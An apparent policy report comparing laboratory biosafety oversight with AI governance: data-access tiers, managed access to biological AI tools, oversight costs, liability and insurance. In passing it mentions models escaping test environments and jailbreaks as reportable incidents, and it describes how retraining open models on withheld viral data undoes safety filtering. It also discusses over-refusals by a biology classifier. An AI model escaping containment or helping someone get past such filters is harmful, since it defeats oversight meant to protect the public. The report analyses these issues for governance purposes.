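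According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people were approved at the end of 2024, or about 39 people per institution. That year the programme carried out 196 inspections and barred 18 people. Laboratories reported 9 losses and 273 releases, a category that includes a worker's exposure through a needlestick or spill. None of the releases made anyone ill. The programme referred 14 matters to the FBI and did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

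Since 2003 the programme has recorded no confirmed thefts from registered institutions, no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness in the general public from regulated work. This is a good record, but weaker evidence than it sounds. It depends partly on institutions reporting honestly, which Texas A&M failed to do after its brucellosis case. Serious releases are also rare enough that luck affects the record. Even if the chance of one were 10 percent a year, there would be about a 10 percent chance of going 22 years without any (0.9^22 ≈ 0.10).

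### Lessons and cautions from the programme

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, studied the programme as a possible model for licensing AI developers. Its report, *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), reviews the published evidence and draws on interviews with three former CDC officials who had been inspectors for the programme.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya were most interested in how laboratory rules cover research as well as finished products. Most licences apply when a company sells something, but a pathogen is dangerous as soon as someone has it in a freezer, and an AI model with dangerous abilities can leak before its developer releases it. They therefore think AI developers might need a licence to train high-risk models, with lighter treatment for everything else.

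The former inspectors conclude that the registration system has been effective. Between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered, officials suspended or revoked ten registrations. From 2014 to 2021, officials received 113 requests about potentially restricted experiments. Twenty needed approval, and officials refused eight of those because the work could have made a human disease harder to control. These figures show that officials were willing to say no, but not how many accidents or thefts the refusals prevented. The former inspectors also had some incentive to judge their own work favorably.

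The programme employs its own inspectors, most of whom have advanced degrees in relevant subjects. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would add outside experts to advise the inspectors on new research. They expect governments to have more trouble hiring good AI inspectors, because these people can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting.

Their main caution is about lists. The American rules apply to named agents already known to be dangerous, so apart from a few specified experiments, a scientist could engineer a worse version of an unlisted virus without coming under them. Lists can also disrupt harmless work. In 13 documented cases, uncertainty over whether a microbe counted as a listed agent led to the destruction of a collection.

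A list of dangerous AI models would probably go out of date much faster than a list of pathogens. Thresholds for training compute miss small specialised models.

Canada combines a list of the most sensitive agents with case-by-case judgement. Laboratories need a licence to work with human pathogens in general, and those doing research must submit a plan for managing its risks, including misuse of the results. The listed agents have stricter rules but account for only 0.2 percent of regulated work. An American system built around such a list would miss most of the work that Canada's system covers.

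Judging each case is difficult when nobody can predict the result. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether regulators could replace the list by predicting how dangerous an organism would be from its genetic sequence. It concluded that such predictions wouldn't be reliable enough to use in regulation for decades. AI developers also have trouble predicting, before they train a model, what it will be able to do. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest keeping checklists for known dangers, adding case-by-case assessments and several independent layers of protection, and possibly pausing development when the evidence is too poor to judge.

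They also point out that people can prepare for a checklist. A survey of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced inspections uncovered more of the serious ones. For AI, they recommend keeping some tests private, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, and someone else could use the same test to train a more dangerous model.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

New data about a dangerous virus starts out in the laboratory that produced it, so a regulator can act before anyone else has a copy. The most direct proposal for applying laboratory-style controls to AI relies on this. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the proposal in Science in February 2026, and a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the details. More than 100 researchers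 had called for such controls after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the meeting that led to the first safety guidelines for genetic engineering.

The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name is modeled on the biosafety levels (BSLs), but the numbers don't correspond, so BDL-3 data doesn't have to come from a BSL-3 laboratory.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
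|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with download records and limits on volume |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity and a physical security key |
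| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause severe illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring, also inside a secure environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists run their code where the data is held instead of downloading the data, and reviewers check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study patient records this way. For models trained on the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from taking the model weights out of the environment. Existing environments don't handle large AI training runs, so someone would have to build new ones.

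There is some evidence that controlling training data limits what a model can do. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left viral proteins out of the training data for one version, and that version did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, which learns from DNA, did poorly on human viruses after its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi.

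The levels also depend on an assumption that nobody has tested properly. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to come from functional data, which links a virus's genes to effects such as how easily it spreads. But some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If larger models can learn the dangerous properties that way too, the strictest controls would be on the wrong data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would then have to revise the levels.

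### Existing data and the right of appeal

The controls would apply only to new data. In an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, Jaime Yassif writes that trying to remove data that is already public would probably be futile and could harm research and public health systems that rely on it. She adds that scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need. A rule that starts now could still cover much of the important data.

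Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to the data. She objects to posting it where "no one can track who downloads it" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because quick sharing can save lives. That is sensible, but whatever scientists publish during an outbreak stays public afterwards, so each emergency would add to the data that anyone can use for training.

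They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the system. Its rules would name the virus families, kinds of data and quantities covered, so that scientists could apply them without much guesswork. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, a local or regional committee would check the decision within a guaranteed time, and the board would review the most worrying experiments itself. The rules would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants.

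Researchers could also appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues base this proposal on experience with the National Institutes of Health, whose committees control access to human genetic data. The committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals, and appealing is difficult or impossible. A right of appeal would speed up useful research and protect scientists whose work officials dislike. It would also regularly bring disputed cases to the board, which should help it find badly written rules.

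### Managed access to biological AI tools

Controls on data don't determine who may use a trained model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, January 2026) proposes four risk levels for models trained on biological data. Users would face lighter checks for using a model through a hosted service than for downloading it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may use a hosted version | Who may download the full model |
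|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | A tool that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to avoid patients' immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
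| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and checked against new experiments on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | The same, with a specific project that needs it |

Developers would choose a level by considering how someone could misuse the tool. They would look for features that increase the risk, such as new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but they accept that most developers can't get one.

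Suppose a biologist at a small university in Malawi wants to use the gene-therapy tool in level 3. Her university has no email system, so she applies for hosted access from a personal address, and an automatic check might reject her. Carter and Butchello would let the host accept other evidence, such as membership of a relevant scientific group or a reasonable explanation of her position, and look up the university's website if the name is unfamiliar. Once approved, she could run the tool on the host's computers, which would help because her university has few. The host would watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

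If she wanted to download the model, the host would also check her government identification or speak to her by video. It would look for publications or conference talks, or consider whether her university does relevant work. She might have to complete a short course on preventing misuse, and her licence would forbid her to pass the model on. Some hosted services let users adapt a model with their own data, so she might not need to download it.

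For a level 4 tool, the checks she has passed would be enough for hosted access. To download it, she would need a specific project, and the host might ask for a grant letter, evidence of her university's oversight, or a colleague who knows her plans. She has no grant, and her university has no committee that reviews such work. A letter from her head of department might be enough, since the checks are guidance rather than requirements. That flexibility helps her if the reviewer is fair, but it makes a biased refusal easy to justify. A right of appeal like the one for pathogen data would help her challenge such a refusal.

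Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They want hosts to publish their criteria and apply them consistently. Some of the experts they consulted said that a person should review difficult applications and that access should be free or cheap. Carter and Butchello also note that foreigners may not trust a service run by the US government, and that some scientists fear identifying themselves could make their research a target for funding cuts.

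### Objections to tiers

Checks can delay honest scientists for years. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program was still processing two applications from 2019. It approved one, and the other applicant withdrew. Laboratories that are already registered get quicker answers. In 2025 the program issued 88 percent of its 164 final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days. More than a fifth of the researchers in a 2004–2005 survey said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, though Anderson-Samways and Acharya found the overall evidence on lost research mixed.

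Academics also advance their careers by releasing their work openly. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees says it took years to persuade them to value open-source software, and doubts they would give similar credit for a restricted release. Universities and journals could change this, but a young scientist would be taking a risk by counting on that change.

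A more serious objection is that people can retrain an open model on data that is already public. Some of the researchers who proposed the data levels retrained Evo 2 on viruses that its developers had left out, and it became better at predicting human viral sequences and which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering the training data of open protein models worked and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training could undo the effect.

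Controls on new data can't stop people from training a released model on biological data that is already public, but they can keep more from being added. *The time window before biological AI spreads* says that evaluations before a model's release should account for what it could learn from additional biological data. A developer could extend the worst-case testing that OpenAI did on gpt-oss by training a private copy of its model on the viral data that was left out.

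Rating tools and datasets separately may also miss what they can do together. *From capability uplift to capability governance* argues that what matters is whether combining data, models and other components gives people new speed, scale or autonomy. The Malawian researcher's tool might deserve a higher level if an AI agent could run it alongside ten other tools.

A scientific career does not prove good intentions either. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These scientists might well have passed an affiliation check, so a host would have to rely on monitoring.

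All of this also needs enforcement, which NTI's framework lacks. Like ISO 35001, it relies on voluntary adoption, in this case by developers, hosts and funders, and careless developers are the least likely to adopt it. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and that governments should decide in advance what would trigger action (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*). Funders could start by making managed access a condition of grants, but this wouldn't reach private companies. The data levels would be binding if Congress acted. If it didn't, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the National Institutes of Health write the first version, which would probably also leave out privately funded research. Other countries would need similar rules too, because data posted in one country is available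 in the others.

### Rules that carry over

The history of BSL-4 laboratories is a good argument for writing the rules before building the facilities. Large data centres take a long time to build, so the EU could still make safety and security rules a condition of funding for its planned gigafactories. Adding these rules later would be harder because the sites would already have customers and contracts.

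Someone should also be responsible for the total risk from AI. No American agency had that responsibility for laboratories. A single public body could compare all available AI models, taken together, with a pre-AI baseline, and keep a list of the data centres able to train dangerous models.

An AI oversight body shouldn't depend on the success of the industry it oversees. The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) argues that the overseer in biology should be separate from every agency that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. A department whose main job is to promote AI exports would have a similar conflict if it also decided which models were safe.

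Incident reporting is the easiest part of laboratory oversight to copy. None of the 282 losses and releases that laboratories reported in 2024 caused illness, so officials could learn from nearly all of them before anyone was hurt. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A broader rule could cover near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment, an attempted theft of model weights, or a jailbreak that gives users access to dangerous capabilities. A legal deadline would also stop developers from choosing when to disclose an incident, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.1.

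AI developers, like laboratories, would be tempted to stay silent about safety problems. The Select Agent Program's parent departments run confidential systems for reporting such problems, but received only one report in 2024. AI regulators would do better to collect reports from victims and cloud companies as well, so that they don't depend entirely on developers.

### Where the comparison gives no guidance

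Laboratory licensing works partly because there are few laboratories. The Select Agent Program can inspect most of its 230 institutions in a year, whereas Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models. BSL-4 laboratories also stay expensive, while the hardware needed for a given AI ability keeps getting cheaper. Regulators who can control an ability by licensing a handful of developers this year might have to license hundreds a few years later, or give up on controlling it.

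Governments also can't use the history of laboratory oversight to decide when to allow the publication of model weights. Regulators usually know which pathogens a laboratory holds, but a model's users may discover abilities that its developer missed. A foreign open model can remove much of the reason for withholding a domestic one, whereas a laboratory doesn't become safe to open to the public because a foreign laboratory holds the same virus.

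Biologists have dealt with published sequences for years, mainly by screening orders for synthetic DNA, the next step toward using them. Hacking involves no comparable order to screen, so once a model's weights are public, defenders mostly have to fix their software before someone attacks it.

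## Who pays for oversight

Fixing software before someone attacks it takes skilled people's time, and most of those people don't work for the company whose model found the flaw. Oversight of AI models and laboratories has seven main costs:

- testing a model or laboratory before people use it
- monitoring what they then do with it
- vetting the people who want access
- inspecting the companies and institutions in charge
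- repairing the flaws that turn up
- delays and refusals for honest users
- the harm people suffer when oversight fails

Nobody budgets for the harm, but somebody still pays for it, and spending less on testing or repair tends to increase it.

### What a BSL-4 laboratory costs

The Australian Animal Health Laboratory in Geelong cost A$200 million to build in 1985. Replacing it would have cost A$650–700 million by about 2012, according to the National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012). Those figures cover the whole site, where only about 100 of the 15,000 square metres of laboratory space are BSL-4. The BSL-4 laboratory in Wuhan cost about $44 million in 2014, according to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*.

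*Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites an industry estimate that maintaining a high-containment laboratory costs 10 to 15 percent of its construction cost every year. At that rate, total maintenance spending overtakes the construction cost in seven to ten years. Kazakhstan's Central Reference Laboratory, a BSL-3 facility, cost $102 million to build and needs an estimated $10–15 million a year for maintenance.

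Geelong reported much less, A$6.8 million a year for maintenance and running costs. That figure probably leaves out a good deal, because the laboratory also employed 60 full-time engineers, whose pay alone could have used up most of it. The laboratory had also just spent $25 million on an engineering upgrade. People living within five kilometres bear some of the burden too, since they may not keep cloven-hoofed animals such as cattle and sheep.

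Governments pay for most of this oversight, but they fund construction more readily than upkeep. After the anthrax attacks, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases set up programmes to fund the design and construction of BSL-4 and BSL-3 laboratories, GAO reported. GAO's 2009 review of laboratory accidents found, among other problems, a failure to fund ongoing maintenance. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* (Nisii, Castilletti and colleagues, 2013) called the long-term upkeep of existing laboratories the most urgent issue. It warned that careless planning would create "cathedrals in the desert", and that each new laboratory would leave less money and fewer trained staff for the others.

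A laboratory can also cost money for decades without doing the work it was built for. Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases built a BSL-4 laboratory near Tokyo in the early 1980s. In 2012 the institute was still paying for its upkeep, but local opposition had kept the laboratory from ever operating at BSL-4.

### What compliance does to research time

*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes what a scientist must do to work in an American BSL-4 laboratory. Health screening takes a month or two, and a federal background check 3 to 24 months. The scientist then trains under a mentor until a committee approves them to work alone.

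Entering the laboratory takes at least 15 minutes and leaving takes about 20, including a chemical shower. Someone who goes in once a day, 220 days a year, spends about 128 hours a year, or 16 working days, entering and leaving. On some days, changing gloves and testing the suit for leaks adds 15 to 30 minutes. Work inside is also slow, because thick gloves make it hard to label a tube and a face shield makes it hard to look into a microscope.

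Most laboratories also keep infected tissue in formalin for at least 21 days before anyone may take it out. Scientists have to perform a safety test in triplicate for a new method of killing a virus, and the test can last a month.

Much of this time obviously makes people safer, since a leak test can find a hole in a suit before the wearer goes in. The value of the staff checks is less clear. GAO found in 2009 that nobody had evaluated the cost or effectiveness of the programmes that American laboratories use to detect unreliable employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, a register of laboratories would help with planning but do little for security. Licensing laboratories and their staff might do more for security, but it would cost the government more and slow research on vaccines and treatments.

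### Grants that pay only for the building

After a donor pays for a laboratory building, the host country has to keep paying for filters, electricity and trained staff. A $102 million grant for a laboratory like Kazakhstan's would cover only a quarter to a third of the cost over 20 years, leaving the host to find the other $200–300 million.

A tuberculosis laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda had this problem on a much smaller scale. *Feasibility of establishing a biosafety level 3 tuberculosis culture laboratory* puts the cost of construction at about $130,000 in 2009, and equipment, glassware and a year's supplies at about $400,000 more. The university's research partners paid all the running costs, including salaries, while their studies lasted. The university and its collaborators were supposed to take over afterwards, but once the studies ended in 2011 the laboratory came to depend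 on fees from other research projects.

User fees are a risky way to pay for safety. Fee income falls when a laboratory does less research, but its ventilation costs the same to run. A laboratory that is short of money can postpone maintenance for months without anyone noticing, until something like the damaged pipe at Pirbright lets a virus out. This would harm people nearby, who knew nothing about the postponed maintenance.

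A BSL-4 laboratory in Gabon has done better, partly because its funding is relatively secure, according to its representative at the National Academies workshop. It still has to make its own liquid nitrogen and run two generators to keep its freezers cold.

### Who pays under each form of access to AI

| Form of access | Who pays for testing and monitoring | What honest users pay | Who pays when oversight fails |
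|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The developer, if it tests before release; then hosting companies and public agencies | The cost of their own hardware, filters and security | Victims, and defenders who have to repair the damage |
| General hosted access | The developer | Blocked requests and weaker answers | Victims, and the developer if courts or customers hold it responsible |
| Vetted access | The developer, and organisations that supervise their own staff | Paperwork, waiting and some privacy | The same people, plus honest members who lose access if the programme closes |
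| Output-only access | The developer or the security company that sells the product | Less control, and time spent checking the results | Customers who install a bad patch, and victims of any attack |
| Access to compute | The cloud company, which passes the cost on in its prices | Identity checks and higher prices | Victims |

Open weights shift the most cost to people outside the company that built the model. British and American taxpayers, for example, paid for AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3, which a Chinese company built. A business that hosts an open model has to add its own filters and watch for misuse. Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that these people also get a capable model for free, though the victim of an attack may never have used it.

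### Refusals on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic pays to build and run the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and honest users lose out when the safeguards block them by mistake. When the model came out in June 2026, a classifier caught almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), developing a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The earlier launch therefore benefited Anthropic and most of its customers, while much of the burden fell on people with biology questions. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

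In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. The figure doesn't show how many of the questions still sent there are harmless, or whether the new filter misses dangerous requests more often, though Anthropic says it still generally catches them.

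The model still won't help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, so professional researchers and drug developers can't use it for much of their work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxins from snake venom. A filter would have trouble distinguishing that research from an attempt to make a poison. Professionals can get looser safeguards, and so fewer refusals, through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, but they must pass its checks first.

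Refusals can also drive away a developer's customers. Joseph Perla, whose company directs users' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This gives Anthropic a good reason to fix false alarms, but it could also push the company to loosen its filters too far, because it can count lost customers but has no count of the attacks its filters prevented.

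Refusals do the most damage in an emergency. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions by its attacker to analyse when commercial models refused to help. Commey suggests that providers offer known emergency responders a special mode, limited to one case, with tamper-evident records and a review afterwards. Hospitals and power companies could instead keep an approved model on their own servers. Either arrangement would need funding and testing before an attack.

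### The backlog of unfixed flaws

AI has made it much cheaper to find a software flaw than to repair one. Patrick Garrity's November 2026 review counted 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, in addition to the 217 marked as fixed in the company's public ledger, according to Poireault. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists a similar total, 5,087 reports across 680 projects, but more patches, 629. By these counts, between 4 and 12 percent of the reported flaws had been fixed.

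The higher number is probably closer to the truth. Garrity's search for VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger's fixes. But even by the higher count, many reported vulnerabilities remain unfixed. The dashboard had listed 421 patches in early September, so maintainers added 208 in about eight weeks. At that rate they would need more than three years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

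Some of the queue will be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. It pays six outside security firms to check other findings before sending them. When it skips that step, the maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to do the checking. By early November, curl's maintainer had examined 34 reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

If checking a report takes four hours of work at $100 an hour, checking all 5,087 would cost about $2 million. Checking all 37,966 possible flaws on the dashboard would cost about $15 million. Both estimates exclude the cost of writing patches.

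In August Anthropic announced a Defender Advantage Fund, which will give $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Anthropic had already donated $4 million directly to open-source security groups. The credits pay for using Claude, so they can't pay volunteers for time spent checking reports. They also probably cost Anthropic less than $35 million to provide.

Credits would help projects more if the models could write reliable patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking anything else in the program. Both models had a low success rate, and some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. Results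 would probably be better with newer models or simpler flaws, but for now projects still need skilled engineers to review the patches.

Free scanning helps projects with the fewest people the least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many are overwhelmed. Taxpayers have begun to pay for some of the work of sorting reports. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-assisted findings and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Companies that sell products built on free software could pay for more of the repairs, since they and their customers benefit directly.

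### When a harmful release is profitable

Commey describes a private developer's incentive with a simple formula:

developer's payoff = π − χ × H

Here π is the developer's profit from a release, H is the expected harm, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the share of that harm the developer bears. If χ is 0, other people bear all of it. To judge whether the release is good for society, one also has to count the benefits to other people, B, and all of the harm:

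social value = π + B − H

Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million by publishing a model, and other people would get benefits worth $60 million. There is also a 1 percent chance that the model contributes to $20 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $200 million. The company could pay at most $2 billion before going bankrupt, so χ, the share of the damage it would pay for, is at most 0.1.

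- For the company, the release is worth 50 − 0.1 × 200 = $30 million.
- For society, it is worth 50 + 60 − 200 = −$90 million.

The company would publish the model, and other people would be worse off. It would have a financial reason to withhold it only if χ were above 0.25.

Laboratories can also cause far more damage than they could pay for. Manuel cites a government estimate that an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in the United States could cost $30 billion. But governments own most BSL-4 laboratories, so a government that saves money on maintenance would probably bear some of the loss.

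Making the developer pay for all the harm wouldn't always lead to the right decision. Suppose the expected harm were only $80 million. Publishing the model would bring society a net benefit of $30 million, but a developer with χ = 1 would lose $30 million, because it would pay for all the harm and receive less than half of the total benefit. Commey also points out that a company that hosts a model may withhold it just to protect its subscription income. A government that wants useful open models may therefore have to pay for some of them as well as penalise dangerous ones.

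### Remedies and their objections

Liability raises χ directly by letting victims sue. It should work best for hosted models, because the provider has records of what the attacker did. With open weights, a victim might have to prove which model the attacker used, that the attack would have failed without it, and that the developer is responsible for a copy someone else altered.

**Compulsory insurance** can cover damage beyond what the company could pay. In the example above, a fair premium for the full $20 billion would be $200 million, and the company would no longer publish. If the law required only $2 billion of cover, the premium would be $20 million and the company would still publish. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect models and charge careless developers more. But they have few past losses to base prices on, and one widely copied model could lead to thousands of claims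 at once.

The American nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem under the Price-Anderson Act since 1957. Operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger fund, which together cover roughly $16 billion in damages. The law caps operators' liability, so victims or taxpayers would have to bear any losses above the cap.

**Licence fees** make developers pay for the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application, and can waive the fee for a small company's first application. A fee doesn't give a developer much reason to be careful, since it is the same however safe the model is. An agency funded by fees may also become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

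**Public testing institutes** spread the cost across taxpayers. They can test foreign open models whose developers would never pay a fee, and give small companies expert testing they couldn't otherwise afford. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that became CAISI. The main objections are that taxpayers end up subsidising the safety work of rich companies, and that a test protects nobody if the developer can ignore the result.

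**Safe harbours** give developers legal protection if they accept certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's proposal to offer antitrust protection in exchange for open releases would make those releases more attractive without changing who pays for the harm. It would most benefit large companies that want to cooperate with each other, and would do little for a small company that already publishes its models. Protecting developers from lawsuits whenever a model passes its tests would be riskier, because they would not be liable for any danger the tests had missed, and χ would fall to zero for that danger.

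International funds could help poorer countries pay for testing, secure computing and software repair. Experience with laboratories suggests that such a fund should commit money for running costs before it pays for a building. To cover $10–15 million a year permanently, it would need to invest $250–375 million at a 4 percent return after inflation, about three times what Kazakhstan's laboratory cost to build. It would be cheaper for several countries to share an AI testing institute, much as Nisii and colleagues recommend giving every European country access to existing BSL-4 laboratories through a network. The countries would still depend on donors, who can change their priorities or attach conditions.

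### The burden on small developers

Compulsory insurance would probably burden small developers most, because the cover a model needs depends on the damage it could do, not on the company's income. Few start-ups could pay a $200 million premium. If the estimate of harm behind the premium is right, being unable to pay it is a good reason not to publish the model. But insurers might also charge a new company high premiums just because they know little about it.

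A flat licence fee would burden small companies more than large ones. A fee of $2 million would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.02 percent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. A fee proportional to revenue would take the same share from both. The effect of liability is harder to judge, since a lawsuit could ruin a small company, but a company with few assets also has less to lose by taking a large risk.

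Exempting small developers from testing altogether would be a mistake, because a company with ten employees can retrain a powerful open model and make it more dangerous. Governments could instead require testing based on what a model can do, and have a public institute test small companies' models for free.
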